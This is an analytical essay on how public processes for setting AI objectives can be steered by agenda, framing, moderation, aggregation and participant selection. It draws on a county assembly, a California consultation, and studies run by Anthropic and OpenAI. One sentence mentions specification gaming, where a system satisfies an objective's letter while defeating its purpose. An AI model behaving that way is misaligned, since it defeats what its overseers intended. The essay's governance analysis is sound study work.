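# How public deliberation over AI objectives can be steered: agenda control, framing, facilitation, organised campaigns and participant selection

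## How the public is asked to set AI objectives, and where the result can be steered

Anyone who builds an AI system has to decide what it should aim at, including which requests it refuses, whose interests it weighs and how much risk it accepts on a user's behalf. A small number of decision-makers still settle most of this, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. But governments and some AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to ask the public about some of these choices through citizens' assemblies, surveys and online consultations. A target-setting process is any procedure meant to set what developers train or instruct an AI system to aim at. The organiser, often called the "convener", is whoever commissions or runs it. The organiser's many choices before, during and after the public speaks can change the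 result, as can participants' choices about what to say and whom to bring along.

### Why use a procedure at all

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) gives two reasons against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into AI. First, no current theory seems to be the whole truth, because each either has implications that strike people as badly wrong in some known case or leaves too much open. Second, even someone who had found the true theory could not reliably convince everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles when people disagree about morality.

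Gabriel considers several ways to choose principles for AI. One is to look for principles that people with very different outlooks already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask which principles people would pick if they did not know their own place in society. A third is to combine the views people actually have, by adding them up or through voting, discussion and civic engagement. Assemblies and consultations are examples of this third approach. In a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel argued that the right principles for an AI system to follow are those that come out of a fair process, because they can be justified to the people the system affects.

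*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) explains why the public might be given a say in AI objectives. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user. Its makers could defend the refusal if they knew for certain that buying meat was wrong, but they don't, and Steingrüber and Baum call this missing defence a "justificatory gap". A public procedure offers a political defence instead, which is that everyone the rule affects had a say in it, including those who dislike it. This defence matters most where people have no easy alternative to the system, because a user who can switch to another assistant or buy the meat in person has not been coerced.

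This argument is about authority. Another argument, about accuracy, usually rests on Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the electorate grows. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet those conditions, and that the theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. People who have all heard the same four speakers are especially unlikely to judge independently. The case for asking the public therefore has to rest mostly on authority.

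Steingrüber and Baum point out that any procedure needs rules about who votes, how, and what counts as fair discussion. These rules contain moral assumptions, such as that all votes count equally, and some of the people affected could reasonably reject them. Unless the rules can be justified, the output cannot be either. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem and do not think it fatal. In practice, it arises over more mundane choices than whether votes count equally. Someone has to choose the mailing list, the question and the speakers before the public is involved, so the public cannot have authorised those choices.

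### Three forms

Some organisers choose a panel by lottery, a method called sortition, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. The panel typically meets for several days, hears experts and votes on recommendations. In May and June 2026, a panel of residents in Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends deciding how their county government should use AI.

Others survey a recruited sample. *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on the eighth Global Dialogue, in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what economic future they want from AI. With an average of about 16 people per country, the sample can give a rough global picture but very little information about any one country.

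The remaining form is the open online consultation, which anyone may join. In May 2026, California opened its Engaged California platform to every resident for a consultation on AI (California Governor's Office, 2026, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*). The forms can be combined, as in California's plan to follow the open phase with live forums for a smaller group selected to reflect the state's workforce.

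### Seven stages, followed through one county

A public process for setting AI objectives has up to seven stages: recruiting participants, setting the agenda, wording the questions, informing participants, holding the discussion, aggregating the answers, and turning the result into a training target. Skipping a stage is also a choice, as when a survey has no discussion or a consultation gives participants no information.

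Snohomish County has more than 870,000 people and is part of the Seattle metropolitan area. The idea of an assembly there grew partly out of news reports that city officials in Washington were using ChatGPT to answer constituents and draft policy. KNKX, one of the outlets behind those reports, later followed the assembly, and its *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) is the fullest account. Civic Genius, a nonprofit within the National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. The assembly illustrates the first six stages rather well but the last only by analogy, because the panel considered a government's use of AI rather than the objectives a model learns.

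Recruiting for the Snohomish County assembly on AI began with some 15,000 letters to addresses from the voter file and tax records. Civic Genius hand-delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers, hoping to reach people with no permanent address, and it paid participants $500 for roughly 40 hours of work. These figures come from *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with the company Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive spoke at the assembly. A software tool then drew the panel from those who volunteered, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, and the 40 people chosen were a cross-section of the county by age, gender, race, ethnicity and geography. Thirty-two turned up on the first day and 29 stayed to the end, though New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number who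 deliberated as 40. People had therefore selected themselves at least twice, by answering a letter and by staying, and a panel can match its county on all five traits while leaning one way on AI.

The agenda is the set of questions and options that participants receive, and their order. Civic Genius called its central question the "remit". Jessica Rhodes, a participant who was "very against AI", wanted more time on the environmental impact of data centres. She complained to KNKX that the facilitators, who ran the discussions, were "very dismissive" and kept pulling the group back to the topic. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, answered that they had to balance free expression against everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations on their own time, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators included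 these in the final report as a separate appendix. Ending the county's use of AI seems never to have been open to participants. The county already had a long list of AI tools, including one that prompts 911 operators with questions to ask callers, and Hillary Moralez, who had arrived hoping to stop all of it, came to see this as "completely not an option".

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, an early announcement, describes the panel as considering how the county should use AI to make services "more effective and efficient". A later page on the assembly gives the question as how your local government should use AI. Only the early wording specifies a purpose, but both assume that the government will use AI in some way. Only one panel sat, so nobody can say what a different question would have produced.

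The panel then heard from speakers including academics, a former prime minister of Norway, a city council member who also works for Dell, and the Civic Marketplace executive. None of them worked for the county. A spokeswoman said the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, while Nate Nehring, a county councilmember who backed the project, had recommended sending people from the IT department. Both positions are reasonable, but they would have given the panel different information.

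Facilitators moved people between pairs, small tables and the full room for discussion. They also ran an exercise called "civic theatre", in which one participant played a 911 caller trying to report a heart attack to an obtuse AI operator. Participants then wrote recommendations that drew on what they had experienced, and Moralez was pleased to find that "pretty much everybody hates AI calls". People already hate automated phone lines, so the scene may have changed nothing, but a scene in which an AI interpreter saved the caller's life would have been just as easy to write.

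Organisers choose how to aggregate votes, and that choice can change the result. Participants voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80% to pass. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed. Those with between 50% and 80% went into the report under the weaker label of "broad support". One proposal, that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or classes of job, failed with 79%. If all 29 people voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24, so one person's vote determined whether the assembly counted as strongly opposed to replacing staff with AI. The proposal also combined two claims. Rhodes attributed the disagreement to the cost of keeping every employee while also paying for the software, but someone who wanted no AI at all could also have voted no. A big screen showed the running count during the vote, so late voters could react to it.

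In large consultations, officials often use software to aggregate the comments, because no official can read thousands of them. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how AI helps officials digest the public's input but can also obscure which parts of it are authentically human.

In the final step, the public's recommendations are handed to those who decide what to do with them. In Snohomish they went to the county council, which recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councilmember Jared Mead had already warned that the council probably could not adopt everything and that any policy gets "churned and amended" on the way (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). For an AI model, the equivalent step is turning a sentence such as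 "be fair to everyone" into training data, a reward function and a metric. Bachmann and colleagues list training objectives and metrics among the points where public input could enter, since these choices embed trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety and cost. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that even when people agree on a fair procedure, the measurable stand-in for the agreed objective may be a poor one. This leaves room for specification gaming, where a system satisfies the letter of an objective but defeats its purpose.

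It helps to separate choosing an AI's objectives from building them into the system. According to MINT Research's summary of *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourced judgements, human feedback and written constitutions for AI all lack political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting a target into a machine, and that each works equally well whether the public or a few experts chose the target. That seems right, and it means a company can use a technique with a democratic-sounding name without asking anyone what the target should be.

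### Capture, and what can pass for it

Capture occurs when a process ends up serving a particular interest while still appearing to speak for the public, whether or not anyone planned it. Both conditions are necessary, so an industry that lobbies openly and wins has not captured a consultation, and a badly run survey that favours no one in particular has not been captured.

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is put, when its substance stays the same or nearly so. Gabriel notes that ethical beliefs, like preferences, vary with how a choice is described, so there may be no undistorted answer for a neutral wording to reveal. The two Snohomish questions fall between framing and agenda control, because adding "more effective and efficient" changes the tone but also narrows what the panel has to decide.

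Strategic participation means trying to change the result of a process by misreporting or exaggerating one's views, coordinating with others, or posing as several people.

Suppose a company reports that 70% of participants want its assistant to follow instructions with fewer refusals. The company may have wanted that answer and picked speakers who would produce it. It may have had no preference but advertised for participants inside its own app, and so heard mostly from heavy users. Or a club of enthusiasts may have found the link and answered together. The published figure is the same in each case, but the evidence to look for and the remedy are different. Deliberate steering by the organiser leaves traces in discarded drafts and internal messages, and the remedy is to give someone else control of choices such as which speakers to invite. Unintended bias shows up when somebody repeats the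 exercise with a different sample or wording. Strategic action by participants may show in the timing and similarity of their answers, and it can happen even when the organiser is entirely honest.

"Deliberate steering" looks like the wrong description of the narrow remit in Snohomish, because the stated reason for it would apply whichever way the panel leaned, and no one has shown that Civic Genius had a stake in data centres. But Youngblood praised the final recommendations as "pretty implementable", unlike, say, a ban on all data centres. Organisers understandably want results that a council can adopt, but this is still a preference about the outcome, and it favours moderate proposals over radical ones.

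The definitions are harder to apply when an advocacy group urges its members to take part. Suppose 10,000 people answer an open consultation unprompted, and 40% of them favour some restriction on AI. The group then emails its members, and 5,000 more people respond, all in favour. They are all real people who answer once and truthfully. Support rises to 9,000 out of 15,000, or 60%.

This meets the definition of strategic participation, since the group coordinated in order to move the result. The term implies no blame, as unions and churches do the same before elections and most people call it democracy. It is also capture if the consultation's organiser then reports that 60% of the public wants the restriction, because that presents a particular interest's view as the public's. It is not capture if the organiser reports who took part and how they heard about the consultation. In an election,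 everyone knows who was entitled to vote and roughly how many did, but an open consultation has no electoral roll to check the 15,000 against. The same email would have far less effect on a lottery, where the group's members could respond only if they happened to receive a letter.

### Who would want to steer

Developers have the most direct motive to steer the result. On Steingrüber and Baum's account, if an AI system's rules coerce its users, whoever set the rules is coercing them. A public mandate frees the company from that charge, and the company benefits most when the mandate matches what it already planned to build.

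Industries that sell or buy AI have an interest in the rules as well as the models, and they have a record of getting involved early. In a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles that Gabriel cites, the largest share came from corporations and private industry. The vendor's presence among the Snohomish speakers is still weak evidence that industry swayed the panel. By the executive's own account, the panel wanted to know who answers for an algorithm's mistakes and what happens to their data when someone buys the vendor, which suggests they had not been won over.

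Political movements want results they can campaign on, and sometimes they want the deliberation itself. The campaign behind Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* recruits supporters and organisers of community assemblies to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. The campaign wants many assemblies to be held, whatever they conclude. Wanting more assemblies is a milder interest than wanting a particular answer, but it gives a movement little reason to publicise an assembly that went badly.

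States have reasons both to regulate AI companies and to favour them. When the California Governor's Office announced its consultation, it also boasted that the state is home to 33 of the world's top 50 AI companies and listed partnerships with Nvidia, Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics*, adds that the state's politicians are trying to get tougher on AI while relying on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the budget, and perhaps a presidential run. The consultation's report came out in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), an account drawn from the governor's office, the strongest support was for holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting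 rules for safe use. The industry is unlikely to have chosen these priorities, but they are consistent with the AI laws the governor was already promoting, so either an honest process or a steered one could have produced them.

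## What the organiser decides in two company-run processes

The organiser's choices are easier to examine in two processes that AI companies ran than in a finished report such as California's, because the organisers published their data and explained many of their decisions. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran one in 2023, and OpenAI published the other in August 2025. Neither company seems to have set out to rig anything, but both made many choices before and after the public gave its views, and several of those choices tied the result to documents the companies had already written.

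### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles chosen by a small group of developers. A model compared possible responses and picked the one that best fitted a principle such as "choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Further training then made responses of that kind more likely. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the American public for principles, trained one model on the public's list and another on the company's, and compared the two.

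Huang and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and geography, but the company's tools did not allow the same for race. They also screened people for familiarity with generative AI, because their pilots without a screen had attracted a lot of spam. To pass, a person had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. The researchers assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many of those people would have failed it.

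The screen favoured people who already found AI interesting enough to talk about. We don't know whether it also favoured any particular view of AI, partly because the team chose, for privacy reasons, not to break down the answers by demographic group. The team could instead have used an attention check, which catches careless respondents without measuring their interest in the subject.

Participants then used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organisers required each participant to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. This reduced repetition and nonsense, but it also meant people read other ideas before writing their own. The earliest participants read mostly the organisers' ideas, because the site opened with 21 seed statements written as examples. Seven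 of these came from principles in the company's constitution. The others covered a deliberately wide range of topics, including helpfulness, free speech and the needs of marginalised communities.

Huang and colleagues admit that their choice of seeds was subjective, but they think it unlikely to have mattered much. The site eventually held 275 statements, and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. The contents of the final document support their view. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) appear among its 75 principles, either alone or merged with something similar, compared with about 40% of all statements. None of the eight seeds that the team had tagged as potentially controversial got in as written. Some of the public's most distinctive principles, including one about accommodating people with disabilities, did not come from seeds.

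Five of the company's seven seeds got into the public's constitution, though, compared with four of the other 14. Most of that gap is probably due to blandness, since few people will vote against a statement that AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty, whoever wrote it. But the principle about the "least threatening or aggressive" response appears word for word in both constitutions because the organisers took it from the company's list, turned it into a seed, put it to a vote and then turned it back into a principle. Huang and colleagues count roughly 50% overlap in concepts between the two constitutions and describe the public's as largely "self-generated", but they created some of that overlap themselves by using the company's principles as seeds.

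The seeds may also have changed what participants wrote themselves, and searching the final list can't detect that. The organisers used seeds to influence what people wrote, and the seeds evidently had that effect, since people in pilots without them were often confused and proposed things that were out of scope. The organisers could have measured the influence by randomly splitting participants into two groups, giving each group different seeds and comparing the resulting constitutions. Without such a test, "probably small" seems a fair guess about the seeds' effect.

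Moderation affected many more statements than seeding did. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the moderators removed 852 of them, about three quarters, leaving 275. Using criteria they had set in advance, they removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, too garbled to understand, or irrelevant. Where they could, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. Many of the deleted statements may have been duplicates, and removing those would have lost little of the public's input. But the moderators had to judge which statements were "offensive" or "irrelevant", and this gave them some influence over the outcome.

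The moderators deleted the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. For a similar reason, they removed a statement that AI should keep up with current events, which no change to a constitution could achieve. These deletions made sense if the only purpose was to produce training principles for a 2023 chatbot. But the person who wrote the first statement had a view about how AI should respond to crime, and the deletion meant that nobody learned how many others agreed. The organisers could have left it in the vote and listed it afterwards among requests that the company could not yet meet.

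The deletion also suited the company, since few customers want a product that might report them to the police, though nothing suggests this was the motive. The technical reason no longer applies, because an AI agent that can send emails can report a crime. In its final form, the public constitution says only that the model should be law-abiding and should not encourage or assist unlawful acts.

The team ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every opinion group on the site tends to agree. They based the cut-off on the company's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, and accepted the public's statements from the top down until they had the same number. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.70, close to the cut-off, so a small shift would probably have moved a fair number of statements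 in or out.

Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off because they thought training was more likely to work if the new list resembled the old one in length and density, and because they wanted a clean comparison between the two models. Both reasons are sensible, but neither concerns how many principles the public wanted. The team mentions alternatives, such as matching the number of principles instead of ideas, which would have given 58 principles rather than 75. They could also have kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training, which would have left some role for statements that divided people. Under the cut-off, a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare both dropped out, so the model got no guidance from the public on how to trade them off.

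The organisers then merged similar statements. Three people did this independently and settled their differences by consensus, but participants never voted on the merged versions. One principle is to choose the response that most encourages the common good, inspires peaceful dialogue and helps communities flourish. It combines three statements, and someone could easily agree with one but not the others.

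Rewording the principles for training changed their meaning more. The training method compares responses, so the team had to turn each rule into a comparison. One seed statement was "The AI should never provide information unless it's very confident about its validity". The final version favours whichever response is "least likely" to break this rule, which allows a doubtful answer as long as the other one is worse.

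Under another principle, the AI should choose the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed it probably wanted an AI that does not frighten people. When the researchers asked the public's model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the company's model wrote one. Participants could not see such consequences because their part ended with the vote. Huang and colleagues suggest that future organisers show people examples of model behaviour before they vote.

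The two models differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on maths and general knowledge, and human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, though they rated the company's model slightly higher on harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But on a test of how closely a model's answers match Americans' political opinions, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower across the political spectrum. The team thinks the public's principles about impartiality made the model decline more often to give an opinion. So following the public's principles can make a model's answers match the public's opinions less closely. The team acknowledges that none of these tests directly measures whether a model follows its constitution.

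Huang and colleagues describe an experiment, not a company policy. The experiment predates the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, so it isn't evidence either way about whether the public had any part in that document.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study and CoVal

The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank possible AI responses and compared their rankings with the Spec.

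Participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third of participants were in the United States. They had to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that this requirement and others biased the selection. Since the company could handle answers in other languages, it could presumably have translated the questions too. In a country such as India or Mexico, the English requirement probably favoured people with more schooling, but how that changed the results is unknown.

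Participants in the 2025 study never reviewed the Spec itself. They saw only prompts, meaning requests from imaginary users, with four possible responses to each. In earlier pilot studies, which OpenAI mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, around 1,000 people had reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour. Showing people only responses has an advantage, because most find a response easier to judge than a clause in a long policy document. It is also harder to agree unthinkingly with a specific response than with a principle like "be respectful".

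The drawback is that the organiser picks the cases. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same study in more detail and lists 12 principles from the Spec that the prompts covered, including fairness, empathy, and the limits on erotica and political manipulation. The company picked these because people could plausibly disagree about them. That is a reasonable use of participants' time, but the study had no obvious way to cover an issue that the Spec overlooked. The organisers could have asked some participants to supply prompts from their own lives.

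Language models also wrote the responses. A model first generated different points of view on the ideal answer, and a model then wrote responses to match. Someone who wanted a different answer could only rank the four on offer and explain the problem in writing.

After ranking the responses, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. They could also add criteria of their own, but OpenAI did not show these to anyone else, so each has only its writer's rating. On Polis, hundreds of people can vote on one participant's idea. Everyone who saw the prompt, about 17 people on average, rated the ready-made criteria. Hitzig and colleagues concede that these may have anchored people's answers. A second round, in which participants rated one another's suggestions, would have treated the two kinds of criteria more equally.

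The result was CoVal, a public dataset with 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. It comes in two versions. The full version contains what remained after language models filtered out unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory entries. For the core version, language models and human reviewers merged and reworded the criteria, then kept at most four highly rated ones per prompt that did not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

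Merging can also add an answer to a criterion that originally only raised an objection. One prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In the full version, one criterion calls for the response to discuss the possibility that a basic income reduces people's incentive to work, and to treat it as a serious consideration. Another suggests a basic income that stops people starving but does not pay all their bills, so they still have a reason to find a job. The core version seems to combine the two in a criterion that calls for a discussion of work incentives, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives".

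Deciding which criteria conflict is also a judgement. For a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core version includes criteria that the response should avoid expressing personal opinions and should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would support both, but a parent with traditional beliefs would be unlikely to consider them compatible.

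Overall, the pruning seems to have done little harm to CoVal's ability to predict which responses people prefer. Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and the full and core versions did about equally well. The criteria therefore capture some of what people want, but far from all of it. However, the test would not detect a change like the one in the basic-income example unless the responses happened to differ on that point.

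Hitzig and colleagues scored OpenAI's own models on the core criteria and found that the models generally satisfied two out of four. They take this to mean that the models largely agree with the crowd, but they could equally have written that the models miss about half of what the crowd most wanted. They explain how they got the number, so readers can decide for themselves.

### What 80% agreement can show

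The best-known result of the 2025 study is that people agreed with the Spec about 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement between participants and the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model that OpenAI instructed to apply the Spec and rank the same four responses that participants had ranked. It is decent evidence that, on these prompts, people's preferences broadly matched the Spec, at least as GPT-5 Thinking interprets it. Agreement was particularly high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity.

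The 80% figure does not mean that 80% of people approve of the Spec, which participants were never asked to read. If agreement means putting two responses in the same order, as it usually does with rankings, tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement, so the figure should be compared with 50% rather than zero.

A better comparison would be the same ranker without the Spec. As OpenAI points out, the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, and this probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. It might therefore agree with people fairly often without the Spec. Of the 80% agreement, the Spec would account for only 5 percentage points if the ranker reached 75% without it, but 25 points if it reached 55%. The company could also give the ranker a Spec with some of the rules reversed and measure how far agreement fell.

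The average also depends on the mix of prompts, which OpenAI chose. Suppose people agree with the ranker 90% of the time on easy prompts and 40% of the time on contested ones. If 80 of every 100 prompts are easy, the average is 80%. If only 50 are easy, it falls to 65%, although nobody has changed their mind. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might well disagree, which should have lowered the average if anything.

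The disagreements that did appear, which OpenAI reported openly, were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. They matter more than the average level of agreement, because a company needs a public mandate far more for deciding what its models may write about a politician than for making them honest.

### Who has the last word

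OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read people's views and drafted proposals, and a model checked these against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed some preferences that the model missed, such as wanting a response to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The first method is easier to scale up but depends heavily on how the ranker interprets the Spec.

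Participants were not asked under either method whether the proposals were what they meant. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and accepts that the only way to know for sure would be to go back and ask them. It could have done so when 685 people returned to rank more responses for the CoVal test, by having them also spend ten minutes on the proposed rules.

The proposals went to an internal review instead. The reviewers weighed them against safety policy, product changes already under way, practical limits, and risks that would not show up in the data, such as mass manipulation. They adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also favoured a proposal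 for more tailored political content, but OpenAI did not adopt it because someone could use such content to target individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which fitted the company's existing intentions, but OpenAI put this off until it had better safeguards.

This looks a bit like cherry-picking, in which a sponsor adopts the proposals it already liked and drops the rest. The change OpenAI adopted in that summary only clarified an existing rule, and it postponed the two bigger changes. But it is hard to see how the refusals served OpenAI's commercial interests, since erotica would presumably sell. There was also a decent argument for overruling the participants on political content, because someone ranking four responses to one imaginary user has no particular reason to think about a campaign that sends a million tailored messages.

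OpenAI makes a similar point, noting that participants judged each case in isolation and did not weigh principles against one another. But the company designed the study that way, and an organiser who asks narrow questions can always overrule the answers for being narrow. A longer discussion that laid out the risks would have given participants a chance to answer the objection. OpenAI would then have found it harder to ignore those who still wanted tailored political content.

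A research project on Spanish local government shows how one might measure selective adoption more systematically. Previous research had relied on case studies, according to the University of Westminster. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) set out to explain what happens to the proposals that citizens make in participatory processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith, who describe the project's methods, report that the researchers tracked 611 proposals from 39 processes in 25 municipalities to find out which became policy, which the authorities modified and which they ignored.

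This design is strong because it counts failures as well as successes. If a company announces ten changes that came out of a public consultation, that is impressive if the public made 12 proposals but not if it made 200. Even the adoption rate can mislead, because the company may have been planning nine of the ten changes anyway. To detect cherry-picking, an outsider needs a full list of the proposals, the outcome of each one, and ideally a record of what the sponsor intended before the consultation. OpenAI's public dataset is valuable because it lets other researchers recheck what participants preferred, but those preferences don't show what happened to each proposal.

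OpenAI keeps the final decision on changes to its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff from fields such as research, safety, policy and law approves the final version. The main reason is that no one person can keep track of all the rules, the training process and the effects on the world, so a change that looks harmless to one reviewer may worry another. The Spec also ranks its rules. Some are hard limits that users cannot override, for instance on help with catastrophic harm, while others are defaults, such as those on tone and style. The 2025 study came with a warning that the higher a rule ranks, the less likely public input is to change it.

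These are good reasons for OpenAI to have the power to block a dangerous change, but weaker reasons for it to have the final say on tone, where a poor choice would do little harm and the company could reverse it within weeks. OpenAI could promise in advance to adopt whatever participants prefer on such questions, which would give the public real power over some minor decisions.

A more radical answer is to take the process away from the companies. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments. Their proposal is about how fast the most advanced AI should develop, not what a model should aim at, but their argument for independence applies to both.

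The essay compares the race to build AI to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. They would all prefer a share of the stag, and chase hares only when they stop trusting one another. On this view, companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but each needs assurance that the others are slowing down too. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Landemore and Tang reply that even an honest evaluator cannot reassure a rival if the laboratory hired the evaluator and set the risk thresholds, because the rival has no way to be sure that the evaluator is honest.

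A sceptical member of the public is in much the same position as the rival. OpenAI chose the prompts, built the ranker and reviewed the proposals, so even if it did this fairly, outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains more broadly that the executives and officials who make such decisions face no political accountability.

Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be the people best placed to run a global deliberation, because the infrastructure exists to ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in the same week. That would fix the problem of small samples, but it would not change who writes the question. A slanted prompt would be just as slanted if it reached 300 million people instead of 1,000, although the larger number would look more impressive.

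Somebody would have to set an independent assembly's rules and pay for it, which raises the bootstrapping problem again. An assembly independent of companies and governments also has no obvious power over either. A company would still decide whether to train its models on the assembly's conclusions, unless a law or a binding promise took that decision away.

A less ambitious option is to split the work between the company and an outside body. The outside body would choose the participants and the prompts, and ask the participants to approve the final wording. The company would keep a veto but would have to publish every use of it, with reasons. Outsiders could then see how often the company overruled the public and on which questions.

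## Recruitment and selection by lottery

An outside body that took over choosing participants would probably use a lottery, the standard safeguard against hand-picking. Because most people decline invitations, organisers first invite a large random sample of the population rather than drawing the panel directly from it. The people who volunteer form a pool, and software draws the panel from it at random, subject to quotas. For a panel of 100, a quota might require that 20 to 23 members have a degree.

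Quotas can correct a lopsided pool, but only on traits that the organiser chose to ask about, and only if volunteers answer truthfully.

### Who gets a letter, and who answers it

Even random invitations have to be drawn from a list, and the records used in Snohomish County, for example, could miss people with no permanent address. In Germany, municipalities keep the population registers, so a national assembly has to get its names from a limited number of town halls. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes an assembly on nutrition whose organisers wanted to send 20,000 letters to people in no more than 80 municipalities, while giving every resident of the country an equal chance of an invitation. Survey researchers would normally pick 80 places with probability proportional to population and send 250 letters to each. That fails if there is a cap on letters per place, and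 a village may have fewer than 250 people to write to. An organiser in a hurry could leave out the villages, and nobody would notice from the final panel unless it had a quota for community size.

Most of the skew probably comes from who responds to the invitation. *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies* reports that usually fewer than 10% of people respond, and often far fewer. People with less money, less spare time and less interest in politics are less likely to attend assemblies in general. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that in a Lisbon citizens' assembly, where the organisers did not use quotas to correct for this, participants more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, much like elected politicians.

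Paying participants helps recruitment to some extent. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes, asked a panel of 50 residents to give away €25 million of her inheritance. Members of this "Good Council" received €1,200 per weekend, compared with €100 for members of Austria's official Climate Council. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) found that 14.2% of the 10,000 people invited signed up, compared with the roughly 5% expected from past experience. Pay doesn't explain the whole difference, since the project was also in the international news and offered the chance to give away a large sum. But financial motives mattered most to unemployed people and to those with less interest in politics, two groups that assemblies struggle to reach.

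The pool was still badly skewed. The share of university graduates among the volunteers was 2.3 times their share of the population, while for people with only compulsory schooling the ratio was 0.38. People who thought Austria's wealth distribution was fair were also underrepresented, signing up at about half the rate expected from their numbers.

Quotas corrected nearly all of this. The organisers set quotas for 35 categories across nine traits, including that opinion about wealth. The final panel differed from the population by an average of only 1.5 percentage points per category. The large pool made this possible, since even the group with only compulsory schooling had 126 volunteers for 12 seats. Quotas are harder to fill from a smaller pool. *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* reports that organisers invited 5,000 people to fill 80 seats at an eight-day assembly on AI in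 public services in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. If 5% had volunteered, there would have been about three people per seat, compared with 28 for the Good Council.

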